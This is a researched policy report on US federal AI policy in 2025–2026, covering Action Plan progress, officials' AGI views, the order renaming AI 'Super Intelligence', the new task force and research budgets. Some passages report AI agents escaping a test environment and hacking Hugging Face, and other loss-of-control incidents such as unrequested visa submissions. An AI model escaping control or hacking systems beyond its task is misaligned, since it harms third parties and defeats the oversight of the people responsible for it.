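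Ball took the prospect of very powerful AI more seriously than the plan's text suggests. Soon after leaving the White House he told 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or even 90%. This complicates the reading of the plan only slightly. Ball, its main drafter, expected transformative AI and wanted a government that could cope with it, but that doesn't show that Kratsios, Sacks, Rubio or Trump, whose policy it was, had adopted AGI as an aim. The government was not committed to any meaning Ball hid in the text for later readers.

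### What agencies had done by late 2026

The fullest account of progress is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, that covers progress up to 27 August 2026. The Wilson Center judged from public evidence that, of the plan's 103 recommendations, the administration had completed a public output for 7, partly implemented 54 and begun work on 9. It could not verify any progress on the other 33.

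About eleven months in, Ball estimated that 30% to 40% of his mental to-do list was done, which he considered good for the time. The auditors measured something different. They gave partial credit for a published draft or a call for applications, so they counted 61 of the 103 recommendations, or 59%, as having at least some public result. Ball was judging from memory how much of what he had hoped for had happened, and as the drafter he has an interest in the answer.

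Progress was easiest where an agency could finish the job by publishing something or opening a programme.

- For adoption, the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, set up a toolbox through which agencies can obtain commercial AI. The Labor Department issued a framework for AI literacy and announced about $50 million in retraining grants.
- In research, the National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, partly with philanthropic money. Its programme for sharing computing power has reached more than 600 research teams.
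- On testing, CAISI published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary joint assessment with its British counterpart of a third, Kimi K3. The auditors found no public record of how agencies use the results.

Projects that require construction or outside partners moved more slowly. The Energy Department picked federal sites for data centers, but the auditors found no completed data center and no new electricity that they could attribute to the plan. The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its export program but had not publicly named a winning package. The Wilson Center blames the slow construction partly on how hard it has become to build anything large in America. That explanation seems reasonable for a plan only a year old.

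Nobody has formally withdrawn a recommendation, and the auditors had no category for abandoned ones, so it is hard to say which have lapsed. Three seem closest to having lapsed. The government had not created the financial market for computing power that the plan recommended for start-ups and academics, although Nvidia and six financial institutions announced similar private plans in August 2026. The auditors also found no new mechanism to enforce the screening of DNA orders and no system for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. Some of that work may be secret.

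Officials acted against the plan in at least one case. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most capable model, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Ball said foreign governments had told him they feared exactly this, that the Americans would switch the models off when they got angry. He complained that the administration gave about 90 minutes' notice.

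## What senior officials have said about AGI

How soon an official expects AGI affects which policies look worthwhile. A ban on selling advanced chips to China, for example, reduces American firms' revenue every year and gives Chinese firms a reason to develop their own chips, which takes a long time. An official who expects AGI in three years could accept both drawbacks, because AGI would arrive before Chinese chipmakers caught up. An official who expects it in thirty years might conclude that the ban gives up sales and still leaves China with its own chip industry by the time AGI matters.

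The value of other policies also depends on when officials expect AGI. A power station that takes ten years to build is of little use to someone preparing for AGI in 2028. Preparing for mass unemployment looks urgent if AGI is expected soon and premature if it isn't. Officials rarely publish their forecasts, so outsiders have to infer them from interviews, speeches and social media posts, where officials choose their words with an audience in mind.

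### Biden's advisers

Ben Buchanan, who had advised the White House on AI, gave the clearest forecast by a Biden official. The New York Times published his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 under the title "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan believes transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade and has been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take that possibility more seriously.

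The interview's title is stronger than a forecast can support. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's predictions, objected that Klein was too certain that AGI was imminent, though he agreed in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that it would matter a lot when it came. The newsletter *Understanding AI* raised the more practical problem that it isn't clear what a policymaker who takes AGI seriously should do. Someone who accepts Buchanan's date could use it to argue for a government programme, strict regulation or slowing down.

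In October 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave as much attention to the possibility that AI would plateau as to the possibility of rapid progress. By January 2025 he was stressing how fast AI was moving, though he did not give a date for AGI. At a White House briefing on 13 January, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. He named "the scale, pace, and breathtaking speed with which AI is going to transform" the world, rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

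With three days left in office, he called Axios with a longer warning. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he thought the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America came out ahead. He worried about lethal weapons becoming widely available, job losses and misinformation. He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer", and argued that the country could seize the opportunities if it managed the risks.

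Sullivan told Axios that private companies now held so much capability that the government would need a new kind of relationship with them. He said this might mean regulation and some support, or "something more ambitious than that". He did not ask for a government AGI programme, and he didn't explain what "more ambitious" meant, so the phrase is weak evidence that he wanted the government to build anything itself.

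Senior Biden officials were blunter in private. They told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from reaching AGI first, which was why they restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. This is a goal of frontier leadership, pursued with unusual urgency. Sullivan also said the investor Marc Andreessen had a fair point that a national security adviser should care whether the world's AI applications run "on American rails", which is a concern about adoption abroad.

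His view had changed little a year later. In a February 2026 interview broadcast by CNN (2026), he said he saw a serious risk that China would overtake the United States, and that it was much easier to count missiles and warheads than to determine AI capability. If he is right about the difficulty of measuring AI, an agreement to limit it would be harder to verify than a nuclear treaty.

### The August 2025 argument

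OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. Expectations were high, partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that many people found the model only incrementally better. By that summer Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

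David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, published his own conclusions on 9 August. He began with the theory he wanted to refute. People he called "Doomers" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Sacks thought that three developments contradicted this:

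- The leading models had clustered around similar scores on performance tests.
- Companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had taken off.
- Models were specialising, in coding or mathematics for example, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.

He added that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". People had to supply the context, write the prompts and check the output, often several times. He therefore considered predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025) and commented that GPT-5 was a pleasing model that supported neither the destructive nor the utopian extreme.

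Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks's evidence is more convincing than Krishnan's conclusion. Clustering counts against one laboratory pulling far ahead of the rest, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because five companies could reach it within months of each other. A single product launch could hardly refute a forecast such as Buchanan's, which ran to the end of the decade. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* blamed the disappointment on a botched launch and on observers whose expectations shaped what they saw. Sacks added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", a caveat that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) put near the top of its summary.

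In the same post, Sacks welcomed the competition among five major American companies at the frontier because it helped the country win the race and kept power from being concentrated. He thought the most likely dystopia was a merger of corporate and state power. That fear would give him good reason to oppose a central government project to build AGI, regardless of when he expected AGI to arrive.

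Over the following months, Sacks said less about the evidence and more about his opponents. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

### How the claims have held up

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need and estimates the longest that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5 at about three and a half hours. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent figures by up to 20%, much less than that increase. Most of the tasks come from software work, so success on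 long ones does not show that a model could do most jobs.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch had measured a rate of about 15 points a year between April 2024 and the end of 2025, so progress on this index continued at about the same pace after GPT-5.

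These results count against the idea that AI progress hit a wall with GPT-5, and they support Sacks's rejection of a sudden take-off fairly well. His observation about clustering also still held in early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company.

His claim about objectives has held up less well. After OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026, hundreds of agents conspired to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”* from the Romanian news channel Digi24. The agents did not invent their purpose entirely on their own, since people had set the test, but they settled on a plan that nobody at OpenAI had asked for, and "zero" is no longer a good description of that.

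Many experts still doubt that AGI is close. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An official could therefore reasonably have doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent, and still could, but Krishnan had no basis for calling the question settled.

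### The officials in charge in 2026

Sacks resigned as AI czar in March 2026. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. He still advises Trump on AI, as does Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, took over as czar in October. He is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

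Michael Kratsios still directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, oversees its AI office, which Cameron Stanley has run since January 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Stanley came from Amazon's cloud business and had earlier led Project Maven, a military AI programme.

Trump describes AI mainly as a contest. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that whoever won in superintelligence would win overall and that the United States led China "by a lot". He mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all" but said the government would monitor the technology, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. On social media the same month, he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a hoax.

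Vice President Vance has addressed AGI more directly. He told the New York Post on 14 September that he saw no evidence that AGI would destroy human life (Arvinte, 2026, *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*). He was much more worried about a steady erosion of privacy. He also distrusted companies that asked to be regulated, because the rules they wanted might protect them from competition law.

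Days later, at a conference in Los Angeles, Vance told AI companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop rather than ask the government for regulation. Digi24 saw this as a break with Trump because Vance was at least willing to consider that the danger was real. On 23 September he said he got "a little worried" when companies announced they had lost control of their tools, according to Blaze Media's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026). A week later he rejected the idea of a machine seizing nuclear weapons but warned that frontier models already posed serious cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

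Vance also worries about AI's effect on the economy. In a speech at Samford University, he said that robots would not take every job but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, according to the Russian newspaper AiF (*Вэнс*). He has said a good deal about how AI might affect people but almost nothing about whether or when it will match human abilities.

Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that there was no reason to pause AI development. He said prosperity would depend on "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence, responsible companies that build it", and on citizens who would not let fear govern them. He thus gave companies the job of building and governments the job of adopting. By then the White House was using "superintelligence" for AI in general,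 so he was not necessarily calling for machines far beyond human ability.

Clayton has made the fullest case for being first. At his confirmation hearing in July, he called AI both an opportunity and a threat and said it was better to try to control something like that, according to 444.hu's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026). He rejected a pause in a CNBC interview on 30 September. In that interview he compared AI to aviation, whose growth and safety the government had promoted together, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, while leading would make the risks easier to address.

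His argument leaves out what America should be first to reach. It applies to AGI, but equally well to next year's slightly better model, so it is an argument for frontier leadership in general. Another difficulty for his argument is that being ahead did not prevent the summer's loss-of-control incidents, which happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that give America its lead.

Clayton treats loss of control as the companies' responsibility. On 17 October he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. His task force was considering mandatory incident reports, and he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, wants the government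 to be able to verify safety claims itself. But he opposes a broad slowdown because he thinks America's adversaries would carry on, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

None of these officials gave a date for AGI or predicted that it would arrive. The clearest forecast from someone who worked on Trump's AI policy is Dean Ball's, which he made after he left the White House.

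### Belief and public position

Officials' public statements may overstate or understate what they believe. Buchanan gave his interview after leaving government, when he no longer had to defend the administration's position. He and Sullivan still had reasons to emphasise how fast AI is advancing, since Biden's costly export controls look wiser if advanced AI is coming soon. Sullivan also told Axios that he wanted to work on the problem in the private sector.

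The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, sees a broader incentive. It argues that the idea of an unstoppable race to AGI gives governments an excuse not to act on the harm that existing systems do, and that both administrations have used every available tool to push American firms ahead in that race. The warning about who benefits from this idea is fair, but the institute's argument doesn't establish that either administration wants AGI, because a government can help companies that want AGI without sharing their goal.

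Trump's officials had reasons to play AGI down. If machines as capable as people were only a few years away, it would be harder to defend light regulation or to measure success by American chips' share of foreign markets. Sacks, a venture capitalist, wrote in his August post that the absence of a single superintelligence was "great news for the startup ecosystem". None of this makes his argument wrong, but making it carried little risk for him.

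Companies also have reasons to play advanced AI up or down, and their critics disagree about which they do. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman in 2025 that Altman had dropped the term AGI to avoid regulation. A year later, Vance suspected companies of talking up danger to get rules that suited them. Their incentives could have changed in that time, because a company that expects new rules anyway has an interest in helping to write them.

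Elections add to the pressure, as voters in 2026 were pushing lawmakers to slow AI down while Trump had promised not to hinder the industry. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls Vance's half-sceptical way of talking about AI a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. That is plausible, since Vance can sympathise with worried voters without supporting regulation. But this is one columnist's reading of his motives, and Vance may believe what he says.

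Remarks that go against a speaker's interests are more informative. Two examples are Clayton's interest in mandatory reporting, since he works for a president who opposes tighter regulation, and Sacks's concession that the race could change. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reported after the Super Intelligence Force's first meeting that the force had assigned a study of AI's risks to the council Sacks leads, so his concession may soon matter. The council will consult outside experts, including Nobel laureates, but Sacks has already said publicly that AGI is overhyped.

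## The 2026 order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The definition in the order's third section nearly rules out reading it as the declaration of a national goal that earlier documents lacked. A reader who saw only the title could take it that way, because researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond the best humans.

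### What the order requires

Trump had announced the new name at the UN General Assembly a week earlier. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), his reason was that "artificial" makes people think the technology isn't real.

Section 1 of the order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives a grander reason. Trump credits American scientists with founding and naming the field, and says today's systems go far beyond what those scientists envisioned. He says the best systems no longer just imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence, and increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

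This passage comes closer than anything else in the order to naming AGI as a goal. But it describes systems that companies have already built and their expected improvement, and it sets no level of capability for anyone to reach.

Section 2 requires agencies to use the new terms in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Under Section 1, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. It is unclear what a civil servant who receives a letter about AI should do to comply.

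Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents. Laws passed by Congress also keep their wording, since a president can't amend them. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), warned that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

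Section 4 is the standard closing text, including the clause on available appropriations. The only cost it assigns is for publishing the order, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy pays it.

The new words spread quickly. By 2 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, had said it was updating its communications. The Marine Corps gave its personnel instructions on the new words on 23 October, and on 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said the mission was to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

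Stanley's remark would be startling if "super intelligence" were meant in the research sense, but the Pentagon said that the office's programmes, industry solicitations and partnerships would continue uninterrupted under the new name. The Marine Corps likewise told personnel in its guidance that SI covered the same technologies as before, and that the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use had not changed.

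### One definition for a fraud filter and a frontier model

For now, section 3 gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. The definition covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

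Suppose a federal benefits agency trains a small program on past claims to spot likely fraud. The program estimates a 93% chance that a new claim is false. The agency holds payment on any claim that scores above 90% until an official has checked it. Meanwhile, an engineer at the same agency asks GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, to find and fix a fault in the payment software.

| Part of the definition | The fraud filter | GPT-6 Astra |
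|---|---|---|
| Machine-based system | A small program on an office server | A frontier model in a data center |
| Objective that people defined | Find claims that are probably false | Repair the fault the engineer described |
| Prediction, recommendation or decision | A 93% chance of fraud | Which lines of code to change |
| Influence on an environment | The payment waits | The software behaves differently |

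Both count as Super Intelligence. The definition has no criteria for how many kinds of task a system can do, how well it does them or how much supervision it needs, so no test result could move a system into or out of the category. If the agency bought a second fraud filter, it could accurately report an increase in its Super Intelligence systems.

The definition fits some advanced systems less clearly than it fits the filter. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed a plan that nobody had given them, so one could argue that they were no longer pursuing an objective people had defined. A lawyer would probably answer that the agents still met the definition because people had set the original test.

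Readers can interpret any federal document issued since the order by replacing "SI" with "AI". For example, Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". With the old term, that sentence could have come from the 2025 AI Action Plan. A successor to the Action Plan could use the new term hundreds of times without any change of policy.

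### The definition due in November

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send Trump proposed legislative language for a permanent federal definition of Super Intelligence. He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, list the changes other laws would need, and recommend any further action by the president or agencies.

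Kratsios's deadline for the draft was 28 November. As of early December there was no known report that he had submitted it, so outsiders could not tell whether it sets a capability threshold. The order only requires him to send the text to the president, so he may have met the deadline in private.

The instructions to Kratsios were awkward. The new definition has to reflect the capabilities in section 1, which describes systems that do more than automate one piece of human intelligence, and the fraud filter automates only one piece. If he followed section 1 closely, he would have to exclude much of what the government now calls SI. He would also need to measure qualities such as amplifying human ingenuity, for which no accepted test exists.

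Keeping the definition wide makes practical sense. Wiley lists laws that a new definition might affect, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the provisions that authorise AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. If Congress replaced "AI" in those laws with a term that covered only systems near or above human ability, agencies could lose part of their legal basis for supporting ordinary AI.

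Public hints also suggest a broad or movable definition. The White House wants one that reflects the "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. Some model would always meet such a definition, as with Biden's definition of a frontier model. Wiley expects Kratsios to build on his September speech to the UN Security Council, which was about economic growth, scientific discovery, competitiveness and the dangers of new international bodies. Those are reasons to favour the technology, but they don't help define how capable it must be.

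Trump could change the order's own definition by himself. Only Congress could change the one in the statute.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October in a social media post. Jay Clayton leads it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Kupor came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Michael from Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member, and David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

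Most of what outsiders know about the Force's mandate comes from a copy of its charter that the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained. The White House had published no official details of the Force's powers when UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* summarised their reports. The charter covers threats to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biological risks. The Force is to work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission on recommendations, which could include a law requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and about people getting around a model's safeguards.

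The Force's main product is a report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force has 120 days to write it, starting from 15 October, when it adopted its charter (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the report is due around 12 February 2027.

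As far as is known, the Force has little power of its own. The White House has not announced a budget for it, and its members' agencies presumably cover the costs. Under its charter, it recommends ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which means using powers that agencies already have. Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. The Financial Express, in *Who is Jay Clayton?*, reports that the Force will not act as an AI research laboratory, which rules out the most obvious way a body with this name could pursue AGI.

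The Force has so far worked on managing risk. Michael is building a system through which laboratories would warn the government of hacks and other incidents. The Force also assigned Sacks's science council a risk study that will cover three subjects, including "model control and accountability". On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and set dates for some of the accord's safety controls.

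Democrats have attacked the Force as too weak. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her point about durability is sound, because a later president could dissolve a body that exists only by presidential announcement. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had not heard about the plans beforehand.

The Justice Department's task force has a similar name but much clearer powers, because prosecutors can already bring cases. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the memorandum of 13 October that set it up. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving SI, advises on legislation, and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It also takes over the work of the "Artificial Intelligence Task Force" that the department announced in January, which covered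 the same technology.

### Branding, ambition or both

Many observers saw the order as a marketing exercise. Hindustan Times wrote that Trump thought AI had a branding problem. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data center in their community. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, placed the order in a series of Trump renamings that already included a gulf and a lake.

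The way Trump has pursued the name since then supports this reading. On 28 November, the day the legal definition was due, he criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence". He added that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. He didn't say who would have to use it, or how a financial regulator would require it. The order binds only the executive branch.

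As marketing, though, the name is an odd choice, and a duller one would probably have done more to calm the public. People who fear that AI will overpower humanity already use "superintelligence" for the thing they fear, and members of Congress had introduced bills to ban it days before Trump signed the order.

That oddity is some evidence for the other reading, that Trump was announcing a real ambition. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), says the name will keep agencies focused on expanding both the technology's capabilities and its uses. In his post about the Force, Trump wrote that many people consider the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, and he may well believe it.

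The two readings are compatible. Most likely, Trump is enthusiastic about AI, wants other people to be, and thinks a bigger name will help. But his enthusiasm does not require agencies to do anything new. The fact sheet's goal of expanding capabilities and uses is consistent with both frontier leadership and adoption, and the order contains no instruction that only someone pursuing AGI would give.

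The order does poorly on the four tests. "Super Intelligence" legally means AI of any kind, so the term does not name AGI as a goal. The order provides no money and requires little of agencies beyond some staff time and replacing a few old logos. The Force is a modest form of preparation, mainly for hacking, biological threats and models that escape control, and these dangers do not depend on whether AI ever matches people at most cognitive work.

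### What would change the assessment

Adding a capability threshold to the definition would be a real change. If Kratsios proposed to reserve "Super Intelligence" for systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, the fraud filter would not qualify, and officials could no longer claim that the country already leads in Super Intelligence. The government would also have its first written standard for a future programme to aim at.

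Even a capability threshold would not by itself show that the government aims to build AGI. The House bill to ban artificial superintelligence defines it by capability, as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and the bill's sponsors want to prevent it. A threshold would be strong evidence of an AGI aim only if the government also committed to reaching it, for instance through a law that set the objective and an appropriation to fund it.

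The Force's report could provide evidence sooner. If it recommends that the government build such a system, or pay a company to build one, that would settle most of the argument about intent, though Congress would still have to fund the work. A proposal to reserve scarce chips or electricity for one very large training project, leaving less for other users, would be almost as strong evidence.

Recommendations on incident reporting and model standards, which the reported charter makes more likely, would not be evidence that the government is aiming for AGI. Plans for dealing with mass unemployment or self-improving AI systems would show that the government took AGI seriously, but not that it wanted AGI.

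## What federal AI budgets pay for

The order that renamed AI provided no money, but the Pentagon had already requested $102.5 billion from Congress in April 2026 for "next generation technology and autonomy", according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). More than half of that is for drones, and Congress may never grant the request. Federal AI research, by comparison, costs about $4 billion a year, though that figure leaves out most military spending on AI.

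### From request to contract

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. The president sends Congress a budget request months earlier, and Congress can appropriate much more or much less than the request. Some money stays available for several years, so a contract signed in 2027 may use money that Congress provided in 2025.

Each stage of the budget process gives a different total for AI, partly because Congress rarely votes on AI funding as such. For example, it votes on a research budget for the National Science Foundation, which then decides which proposals to fund. Nobody knows how much went to AI until the agencies add it up. For fiscal 2024, the Biden administration requested $3.1 billion for AI research. Agencies first put the enacted amount at $3.0 billion and later reported an actual figure of $3.9 billion, though much of the increase probably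 comes from a change in what they counted.

Agencies can also move money within an account. Congress held research funding for fiscal 2025 at the 2024 level, yet the White House estimated that it would be 5% lower. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* suggests that agencies may have shifted money from research to other activities in the same accounts.

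Congress can also provide "mandatory" money outside the annual appropriations through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills with a simple majority. It used reconciliation in July 2025 to pass Trump's large tax and spending law. The clearest AI item in the law was $150 million for an "American science cloud", through which the Energy Department would give researchers AI computing (Almeida, 2026, *$150M DOE Science Cloud Anchors New Federal AI Push*). The law also let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lend up to $200 billion. Some of those loans could go to AI companies, but the Pentagon's description of the programme is mostly about industrial capacity and supply chains.

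### Counting AI research

The main public count of federal AI research comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), through which agencies coordinate their computing research. NITRD publishes it in an annual supplement to the president's budget. The latest, *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), came out in May 2026 and covers fiscal 2024 to 2026.

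NITRD sorts computing research into 12 categories, one of which is AI. Its AI total is the whole AI category, known as core AI, plus the AI portion of the other categories. If an agency spends $10 million on a robot and judges that $4 million of the work is AI research, NITRD records $10 million under robotics and adds $4 million to the AI total. The total therefore depends heavily on the agencies' judgement. In fiscal 2025 the Energy Department reported about $772 million for powerful computing systems and their applications, and counted only $60 million of it as AI.

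The count covers only research and development, so it leaves out purchases such as chatbot licences, AI-equipped weapons and the Pentagon's contracts with frontier laboratories. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* points out that it also excludes classified programmes. On its website, NITRD calls the series "nondefense", which is misleading because DARPA, the Army and the Navy all report into it.

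The table separates defense from civilian research, in billions of dollars. The civilian column includes the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency.

| Fiscal year | Stage | Civilian | Defense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Actual, earlier count | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 2024 | Enacted, earlier count | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | Actual, later count | 3.1 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | Request, earlier count | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
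| 2025 | Estimate from enacted appropriations, later count | 3.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 2026 | Request, later count | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

The two figures for 2024 show why the apparent growth since 2023 is unreliable. NSF, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) account for about three quarters of the difference between the two figures. NITRD did not explain the change, but these agencies probably classified more of their existing work as AI, since they are unlikely to have found so much new money for a year already under way.

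The latest figure for enacted funding is $4.2 billion, for 2025. For 2026, Congress gave all five agencies that the Congressional Research Service reviewed more than Trump requested, so the final AI figure is probably above $2.8 billion, but there is no known official total. NITRD does not appear to have published a count for the 2027 request either.

### Which agencies get the research money

The next table shows where the money in the later count goes, in millions of dollars, and which of the three aims each agency's work serves best.

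| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Closest aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 | Adoption |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 | Frontier leadership |
| Energy, with its nuclear weapons agency | 468 | 646 | 531 | Leadership and adoption alike |
| Pentagon, without DARPA | 483 | 531 | 394 | Adoption |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 | Frontier leadership |
| All others | 543 | 536 | 391 | Adoption |

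Sorted by agency, 56% of the 2025 money went to adoption, 29% to frontier leadership and 15% to both. This sorting is crude, since NSF also pays for AI tools for biologists and some NIH grants improve general methods. But a finer sorting would probably not produce a large AGI category, because none of the agencies gives AGI as a purpose.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a medical research agency, is the largest federal funder of AI research. Much of the AI work it reports involves managing and analyzing large datasets. Better ways to find patterns in patient records would help hospitals even if chatbots stopped improving.

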